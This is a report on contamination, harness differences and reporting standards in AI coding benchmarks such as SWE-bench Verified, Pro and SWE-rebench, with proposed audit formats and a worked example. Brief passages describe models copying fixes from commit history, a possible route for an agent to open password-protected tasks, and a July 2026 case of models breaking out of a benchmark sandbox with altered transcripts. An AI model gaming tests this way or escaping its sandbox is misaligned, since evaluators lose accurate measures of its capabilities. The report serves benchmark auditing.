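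CAIS tested models in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained more from Codex, scoring 50.7% compared with 38.3% in Terminus-2, perhaps because OpenAI's models were trained to use Codex's tools. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but it trails GPT-5.4 by 7.2 points on the same tasks on Scale's leaderboard.

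An evaluator can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points for each harness. Liu and colleagues examined models that appeared on Verified's leaderboard in more than one harness. The typical model's best and worst scores were 15.6 points apart, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 29.8 points apart. By comparison, the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points. Two of the harnesses ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. These submissions came from different teams at different times, so the harness was not the only difference between them.

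Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to be fair to competing models in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. It ran Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on Pro in three harnesses and reported each model's best score. This avoids penalizing a model for an unsuitable harness, but choosing the highest of three noisy scores also favours lucky runs.

Scores may differ less between well-developed harnesses. In a test that Morph describes, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 of 64 Pro tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in a harness called Pi. Differences of this size on 64 tasks could easily be due to chance.

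### Public and private code

Pro's commercial split offers a better comparison, because Scale prepared its tasks in much the same way as the public ones but took them from private code. However, the best scores at launch came from different models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public split, and Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the commercial one.

The next table compares each model with itself, using launch results from Deng and colleagues and later results that Morph copied from Scale's leaderboards. Scale used SWE-Agent for the first four models and mini-swe-agent for the others.

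| Model | Public split | Commercial split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

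The public and private splits come from different kinds of project and may not be equally hard, so the drop in score between them is not a reliable estimate of the inflation on public code. Deng and colleagues obtained the private code from companies that Scale had acquired, from startups founded by its employees, and from outside sellers, and they attribute the lower scores to its greater complexity.

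Comparing how far two models' scores fell removes the effect of any difficulty that affects both equally. GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6's, and by Wang's rule of thumb the margin of error on that difference is about ±7 points. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on more of the public code, or it may be worse at the kind of software that startups write. Answers in the repository's later history are a less likely explanation, since Opus 4.6 gained more from them than GPT-5.4 did in the AWS study.

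Comparing scores on the public and commercial splits can mislead badly when the runs had different limits. Morph lists Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on commercial code, an apparent fall of 33.6 points. The first score comes from the run with loose limits and the second from the launch results. In the launch results, Sonnet 4's score falls by only 8.5 points between the two splits. Opus 4.5's fall from 45.9% to 23.4%, which Morph highlights, may also compare runs with different limits.

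Scores on Pro's held-out split would make it possible to compare two sets of open-source projects, but Deng and colleagues say that Scale will not publish those scores on its leaderboards.

### Tasks created after training

A task written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. SWE-rebench collects new issues every month, runs each model several times in the same harness, and marks results on tasks that are older than the model's release. Its February 2026 set had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of them, about 10 points below its score on Verified in mini-swe-agent.

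A month earlier, the gap would have looked more than twice as large. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and AI-Radar give these scores for January's 48 tasks:

| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about 52% | 65.3% | about 13 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
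| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 points |

For February, SWE-rebench changed both its tasks and its rules, while the models stayed the same. It removed its 80-step limit, stopped showing models worked demonstrations and, for some tasks, began supplying the names of functions that the tests call. Nobody ran January's tasks under the new rules, so the effects of easier tasks and easier conditions can't be separated. Their combined effect on scores was larger than most estimates of the effect of contamination.

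The margins of error on SWE-rebench's leaderboard are also misleadingly small. The ±0.66 points listed for Opus 4.6 reflects only the variation between repeated runs, and a different set of 57 tasks could easily change the score by 12 points. Tasks also go out of date as new models are released. February's tasks predate the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, although they may still be newer than its training data.

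*SWE-bench Goes Live!* introduces SWE-bench-Live, which also uses recent issues. Models score low on its newer tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories, but the cause is again unclear because those tasks could be harder than the old ones as well as newer.

The gaps are even larger on some recent benchmarks. On Pro V2, the repaired version of Pro's public split, Scale Labs reports 99.4% for Opus 5 and 99.1% for Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI reports that Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in Senior SWE-Bench, even though that score ignores code quality. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 38.8% for Fable 5.1 on Real-SWE, which uses private code licensed from companies. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code on both Pro V2 and Real-SWE, so a different harness doesn't explain the 60-point gap. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about ±30 points, but that is still smaller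 than the gap. Its tasks involve work such as billing, tax and moving customers between systems, often across several services, so they may be much harder than Pro V2's even for a model that has seen no tasks from either benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows that a harder test can lower some models' scores much more than others'. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of the previous version, and its grading is stricter. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and dropped from third to last among the six models compared. SWE-2 may be weaker on large tasks, or Cognition may have tuned it to the kind of task in the earlier version, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

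### Agreement between rankings

Contamination matters less to someone choosing a model if every benchmark puts the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

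ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Scale ran four models in mini-swe-agent on both splits of Pro. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first on both and Muse Spark third on both, but GPT-5.4 drops from second to fourth and Opus 4.6 rises from fourth to second. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2.

The published scores give these correlations for all the models that each pair of leaderboards has in common:

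| Leaderboards | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, January and February 2026 | 9 | 0.77 |
| Pro's public and commercial splits (Scale) | 11 | 0.74 |
| Verified (February 2026) and Pro's public split (Scale) | 7 | 0.49 |
| Pro's public split (Scale) and SWE-rebench (February 2026) | 10 | 0.48 |
| Verified and SWE-rebench (both February 2026) | 8 | −0.31 |

The Verified and SWE-rebench leaderboards each use one harness for the models compared here, while Scale's uses two. Effort settings also vary between leaderboards. With ten models, unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.65 by chance, so the last three rows are weak evidence of either agreement or disagreement. The first row is a useful baseline because even two consecutive months of the same benchmark don't rank the models identically.

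The negative correlation depends on two models. Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 tie for first among the eight on Verified, with 75.8%, but take the last two places on SWE-rebench. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.70. This pattern would be expected if those two models had memorized more of Verified than the rest, and Gemini 3 Flash did recite the Django username fix when OpenAI questioned it. However, according to SWE-rebench, Flash slightly outscored the larger Gemini 3 Pro on the tasks for December 2025, so it can do well on new tasks too.

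The eight models are also within 5 points of each other on Verified, where the margin of error is about ±4, so much of their order there is probably due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that neighbours on a leaderboard are easier to tell apart when a benchmark has many tasks and the systems differ widely. On the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs had a statistically significant gap, but no neighbouring pair did on Verified.

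GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 cause most of the disagreement between Pro and SWE-rebench. Without them, the correlation between the two benchmarks rises from 0.48 to 0.95. Leaving out the models that fit worst will always raise a correlation, but there is independent evidence that Scale's set-up lowered GPT-5.2's score, since OpenAI measured 56% for the model on the same tasks and Scale measured 29.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 took about 84 turns per task on SWE-rebench. Scale limited some of its models to 50 turns, and if DeepSeek was one of them, it would often have run out of turns before finishing.

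These pairs change order:

| Models | One result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 leads by 7.2 points on Pro's public split (Scale) | Opus 4.6 leads by 3.7 points on the commercial split |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 leads by 5.7 points on Pro (developers' scores) | GPT-5.5 leads by 16 points on DeepSWE |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 | Flash leads by 0.2 points on Verified | Opus 4.6 leads by 12.8 points on SWE-rebench |
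| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.5 leads by 13.7 points on Pro (Scale) | GPT-5.2 leads by 4.4 points on SWE-rebench |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen leads by 23.1 points on Pro (Scale) | DeepSeek leads by 16.2 points on SWE-rebench |

Contamination that differs between models could cause any of these reversals, but so could the harness or the choice of tasks. Changing the harness from mini-swe-agent to Terminus-2 was enough to reverse the order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks.

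Larger differences between models' Verified scores are more likely to carry over to Pro. Among the developers' scores that Morph collected, five Claude models scored between 85% and 95% on Verified, and they rank in the same order on Pro. Seven other models scored between 80.2% and 80.9% on Verified and between 52.0% and 60.6% on Pro. Opus 4.5 has the highest Verified score of those seven and the lowest Pro score.

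### Pro's rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI reported that the best score on Pro's public split had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium effort in Scale's limited SWE-Agent runs. The 80.3% matches the published score for Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested in its own set-up.

Looser limits alone account for a good part of the rise. Sonnet 4, which was already available when Pro came out, scored 42.7% once Scale gave it more turns and removed the cost limit. Measured from that score, the rise is 37.6 points instead of 57.

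Newer models account for much of the remainder. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported about 56% for GPT-5.2. In the AWS study, Opus 4.5 scored 54.6% and Fable 5 scored 79.1% on the same tasks with the same harness. Some of that 24.5-point rise could still come from answers in the later history. Opus 4.5 hardly used that history, and AWS did not remove it for Fable 5.

Scores on the commercial split also rose steeply, which is the best evidence that contamination did not cause most of the improvement. Scale's best result on that split rose by 33.7 points, from 17.8% at launch to 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, while its best result on the public split rose by 38.2 points over the same period. More generous limits helped on both splits, but models could not have learned the fixes for private code by training on public repositories. Scale has not published results on either split of the original Pro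 for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the same check isn't possible for the models that raised the public score to around 80%.

Pro can also understate progress. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on DeepSWE, but the two models were less than a point apart on Pro, according to OpenAI's own scores.

Changes to Pro itself probably had a smaller effect. In early 2026, Deng and colleagues removed the outdated tests and fixed a problem that made the Tutanota tasks slow to grade, but other errors still lowered scores. According to Morph, one way of running the official grading software timed out after 60 seconds and counted any task whose tests took longer as a failure.

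Some very high scores don't come from ordinary attempts at the tasks. Morph describes a submission to Scale's leaderboard that solved 570 of the 731 public tasks, or 78%. The submitter asked Scale in September 2026 not to publish it, because 371 of the runs contained traces that matched public tests or later versions of the repositories. The submitter had also written seven of the patches after seeing earlier attempts at those tasks fail.

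Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which scored 89.9% on the original public split. On Pro V2's 642 tasks, the top three models on Scale Labs' leaderboard are within 0.3 points of each other, or about two tasks. Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 tasks in V2's subset of especially hard tasks.

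## What evaluators should report

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a rule for anyone who publishes coding scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He imagines an engineering director who reads in a sales presentation that a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and reorganizes a team around it. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that OpenAI, which created Verified, has stopped using it. With an audit trail, the director would also learn:

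- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require, such as function names
- what the evaluator did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains
- the model's score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for competitors' models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks.

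A vague audit trail, like Anthropic's footnote about memorization in the Opus 4.7 announcement, would be of little use. Evaluators also need to state which kind of leak they checked for. Besides contamination and run-time leakage, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) covers leaks in which the harness itself puts the answer into the prompt. Evaluators can check for these and for run-time leakage by inspecting the harness and the environment, but they usually have to rely on the developer for information about contamination.

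For this reason, Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer in their disclosure form. The evaluator also states whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the developer keeps the information confidential.

### A format for the report

The following format combines these proposals with what the experiments on Verified and Pro have shown to matter:

| Entry | What the evaluator states |
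|---|---|
| Task review | Who reviewed the tasks, the verdict on each one, and any detail that the tests require but the description omits |
| Scores | Tasks solved, tasks attempted and a 95% interval, for the full benchmark and the clean subset |
| Exclusions | The identifier of every excluded task and the reason |
| Memorization screen | Its threshold, its two error rates and the number of flags for each model |
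| Dates | Each model's training cutoff and the number of tasks with older fixes |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, effort setting, and limits on turns, time and cost |
| Attempts | Attempts per task, how the evaluator combined them, and how runs that crashed or hit a limit count |
| Run-time access | What the agent could reach on the network, and which commits it could read |
| Transcript review | How many runs people or AI auditors read, and what they found |
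| Comparisons | The difference between each pair of models on the same tasks, with an interval |

Evaluators should report their verdicts on individual tasks because reviewers disagree. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers agreed with its AI agents on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. Publishing the verdicts would let readers recalculate a score using either group's judgement. Such reviews are also getting cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that checks each task for gaps in the description, hidden dependencies on the environment and weak grading.

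Evaluators should report the harness's settings as well as its name, because even small settings can matter. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis that changed only how a harness shortened older tool results as the model's context window filled up. The change roughly doubled the share of fail-to-pass tests that the model passed when the window was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

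Running a model several times on each task can make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. On SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times on each of 284 tasks and reported 43.5% ± 3.3 points. That interval treats the 852 runs as independent, but GPT-5.4 passed 29% of the tasks all three times, compared with the 8% expected if every run independently had the same chance of success. Three runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on three tasks. Using 284 as the sample size would give ±5.8 points, which is probably closer to the right figure. Evaluators should average the attempts on each task, then calculate the interval from those averages.

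For the transcript review, Angulo and colleagues do not count an instruction not to look for answers as a control, because it works only if the model obeys. Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their sandbox, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately.

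Paired comparisons need only two counts if each model attempts each task once. Let *a* be the number of tasks that only the first model solved, *b* the number that only the second solved, and *n* the number of tasks. Then:

difference = (a − b) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator tests models X, Y and Z on 500 tasks:

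| Entry | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Task review | Two engineers read 540 tasks and removed 40; all verdicts are public |
| Harness | The same version for all three models, highest effort, 250 turns, no cost limit |
| Attempts | One per task; a run that hits the limit counts as a failure |
| Run-time access | No network; later commits deleted, earlier ones kept |
| Transcript review | An AI auditor read all 1,500 runs and engineers checked 100; no agent had found a fix |
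| Screen, sensitivity | 60% (flagged 60 of 100 fixes on which the evaluator had deliberately trained a model) |
| Screen, false positives | 4% (flagged 8 of 200 tasks newer than any model's training data) |
| Exclusions | 60 tasks flagged for at least one model; the list is public |
| Filtering of training data | Unknown (the developers keep it confidential) |

The three models get these results:

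| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fixes older than the training cutoff | 500 | 410 | 300 |
| Tasks flagged | 48 | 24 | 22 |
| Full benchmark | 400 of 500 (80.0% ± 3.5) | 375 of 500 (75.0% ± 3.8) | 330 of 500 (66.0% ± 4.2) |
| Clean subset | 343 of 440 (78.0% ± 3.9) | 335 of 440 (76.1% ± 4.0) | 297 of 440 (67.5% ± 4.4) |

On the clean subset, X solved 46 tasks that Y failed, and Y solved 38 that X failed. The difference is 8 / 440, or 1.8 points. The standard error is √(84 − 64/440) / 440, or 2.1 points, so the margin of error is ±4.1. Doing the same for each pair gives these differences in percentage points:

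| Comparison | Full benchmark | Clean subset |
|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | +5.0 ± 4.0 | +1.8 ± 4.1 |
| Y minus Z | +9.0 ± 4.3 | +8.6 ± 4.6 |
| X minus Z | +14.0 ± 4.5 | +10.5 ± 4.7 |

The evaluator can say that X and Y both beat Z on tasks like these, but not that X beats Y. X's lead over Y is statistically significant on the full benchmark, but most of it comes from the 60 flagged tasks. The evaluator also cannot call X and Y equal, because the interval on the clean subset extends to a lead of almost 6 points for X.

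The screen's error rates also make it possible to estimate how much exposure it missed. If *s* is its sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, the exposed share of the benchmark is:

c = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

For X, that is (9.6% − 4%) / (60% − 4%) = 10%, or about 50 exposed tasks, of which the screen would have missed about 20. If exposure raised X's chance of solving each exposed task by 0.45, as in the earlier worked example, X's clean-subset score would still be about 2 points too high. That would account for all of its remaining lead over Y, but not its lead over Z.

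The estimate is rough. With only 8 false alarms in 200 tasks, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, which puts X's exposed share between about 4% and 13%.

### Replacements for Verified and Pro

A better report can't make old tasks new. Evaluators have tried four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Privately written tasks | Training on a public fix, since none exists | Outsiders can't check the tasks or tests |
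| Rotating fresh tasks | Training on a fix before the test | Each round differs in difficulty, and tasks soon go out of date |
| Commercial code | Training on the repository | The owners may not allow release, and the software may be unlike open-source projects |
| Expert-written tasks with a small public part | Training on a public fix, while allowing some outside checks | The repositories are often public, and most tasks stay hidden |

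A rotating benchmark such as SWE-rebench needs some way to compare scores between rounds. When its maintainers change the rules, as SWE-rebench's did in February 2026, they should also run a few models on the new tasks under the old rules, so that readers can tell whether higher scores come from easier rules or easier tasks.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful expert-written sets. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, with solutions and grading criteria. Toptal released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. A typical request is about 150 words long, and a typical solution changes 471 lines.

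Each task starts from a recent version of the project, usually from August or September 2026, and requires a change that nobody has published. The harness hides later commits and blocks internet access. Before accepting a task, the builders confirmed that the reference solution got full marks and the unchanged code got none. They also checked that the grader accepted a different valid solution for 35 tasks and rejected a patch designed to cheat for 30. These checks address the flaws that OpenAI found in Verified and Pro, but they don't cover every task.

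Seven models attempted each task five times. The grading gives partial credit, so the scores are average marks, not shares of tasks solved. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%. The paired interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so Vrdoljak and colleagues do not claim that Opus 5.5 is better. Both models are clearly ahead of the third, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 46.5%.

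They also report two kinds of interval. Rerunning Opus 5.5 on the same tasks would move its score by about ±1.9 points, and choosing different tasks would move it by ±4.7. SWE-rebench's leaderboard reports only the rerun interval.

Unfinished runs show why that entry belongs in the report. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. They list none for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming the repeats earned the model's average mark, counting those 27 runs as zeros would lower Opus 5.5's score by about 3.6 points, which is its whole lead. The true effect could be smaller, because an unfinished run can still earn partial credit.

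The choice of tasks may also favour some models, because selecting tasks that particular models fail lowers those models' scores more than others'. Task authors tried their tasks on Claude Opus 5, and Toptal chose the final 100 to be difficult for current frontier models. The requested changes are new, but the repositories are public, so a model can still benefit from having trained on them.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* mainly addresses unfair tests. Pro's version of the Google Books task is 6,008 characters long and names about 39 pieces of code. *Senior SWE-Bench* contrasts it with a realistic request of 639 characters that names none. Fixed tests would reject many good answers to such a short request, so an AI validation agent follows expert-written recipes and adapts its tests to each submitted solution. To count as a "tasteful solve", a patch must also meet quality standards and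 avoid bloat.

The leaderboard names the harness and effort setting beside each score. With the mini-swe-agent harness, Opus 4.8 at its highest effort got 24.0% and GPT-5.5 got 16.0%. For *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Snorkel AI also read 195 transcripts to find out why the model succeeded or failed.

But Senior SWE-Bench offers little protection against contamination. Its bug tasks come from existing pull requests, and its dataset is on GitHub. The validation agent also introduces a source of error, since two solutions to the same task may be tested differently.

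### The case against private benchmarks

People outside a company can't find mistakes in a benchmark they can't see. The commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* who judged 15–24% of Pro's tasks unsolvable could do so only because Scale had published them. A private benchmark with just as many broken tasks would produce scores that look normal.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, add that a company may both run a benchmark and sell services to the developers it ranks, and could then shape the test, even slightly, to favour its clients. They also warn that if closed benchmarks multiply and their rankings conflict, readers would have no way to find out why.

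They propose keeping the questions private and publishing what the benchmark measures, how its makers built and graded it, and the evidence that the scores mean what the makers say. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works roughly this way. Outsiders could then criticize the method, but they still couldn't discover that a particular test rejects correct code.

An independent organization could hold the tasks instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on data that it keeps secret from the vendors, often after the test as well. NIST doesn't sell face recognition software, so it has less reason to favour any vendor. But an evaluator who tests a commercial language model usually has to send it every task over the internet, and the developer could store the tasks and train on them. OpenAI offers some customers terms under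 which it retains no data. Evaluators could insist on such terms, though they would have to trust the developer to follow them.

Releasing some of the tasks allows a limited check. Even if Toptal chose its 24 public tasks at random and outsiders found nothing wrong with any of them, as many as 10 of the 76 private ones could still be broken, at the 95% confidence level.

The public tasks could also give early warning of contamination, because a model that had trained on them should do better on them than on the private ones. But with so few tasks, a gap of up to about 11 points for a model like Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. Making more of the tasks public would make both checks more informative but leave fewer tasks private. Evaluators can partly avoid this trade-off by publishing private tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders can audit past scores.

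### Canary strings and passwords

OpenAI recommends two ways to keep published tasks out of training data. One is for a benchmark's makers to put a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on at least one of the files.

This works only if developers filter for the code and everyone who copies the tasks keeps it. It also can't protect a fix that was public before the benchmark existed, such as the Django change that added `edit_only`.

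Benchmark makers can put the tasks in a password-encrypted file, which protects them without relying on developers to search for anything. The makers can even print the password beside the file, because an ordinary web crawler won't enter it. Anthropic says its crawler does not access password-protected pages. But the protection fails if even one person posts the unpacked contents or publishes transcripts of successful runs. An agent with web access might also read the password and open the file during the test. As with canaries, the original repository remains exposed.

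Both measures require little effort and are worth taking, particularly for newly written tasks, which have no earlier public copy. Evaluators should report them as precautions, not as evidence that a model hasn't seen the tasks.

### What developers report in late 2026

The leading developers have moved away from Verified, and some from Pro. The coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes neither. It lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an internal set of database migration tasks and an index by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, from the same month, reports some of the same benchmarks but still includes Pro. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the commit history.

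The way developers present scores has changed less. OpenAI's table gives each result as a single percentage with no margin of error. According to a note, each is the "maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among several effort settings, which favours lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and chance varied each score with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be about 1.2 points too high on average.

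OpenAI discloses that it gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode, including one to avoid unnecessary complexity. Anthropic says that it generally takes figures for competitors' models from their developers or from public leaderboards, so its comparisons can mix results from different harnesses.

Outside evaluators sometimes rank models differently than the developer does. On DeepSWE, OpenAI reports 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 72.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), which names Codex as its harness for GPT-6 Astra, reports 68% and 72%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so by Wang's rule of thumb the margin of error on the gap between the two models is about ±8 points in each report, and neither result shows which model is better. When CAIS tested models on Pro, it first reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 in Codex and documented its hardware, which makes the cause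 of any later disagreement easier to find.

Angulo and colleagues had two coders assess how much evaluators disclose in system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, only 13% fully described the harness, the limits and the number of attempts for the evaluation the coders examined, and 5% fully addressed whether the model had trained on the tasks. None covered all five of the paper's types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so these percentages are approximate, but full disclosure was clearly rare.

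### Scores and safety decisions

OpenAI also uses evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging whether a model's capabilities could cause severe harm and what safeguards the model needs. In its audit of Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can give "a false understanding of capabilities", misrepresent the case that a model is safe, and distort research priorities.

An inflated score could lead a developer to add unnecessary restrictions or believe a training method works better than it does. If unfair tests lower the score, the developer might release the model without safeguards it needs.

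OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop. But based on the older set alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed able to exploit most vulnerabilities it was given, and GPT-6 Astra would have seemed only modestly better.
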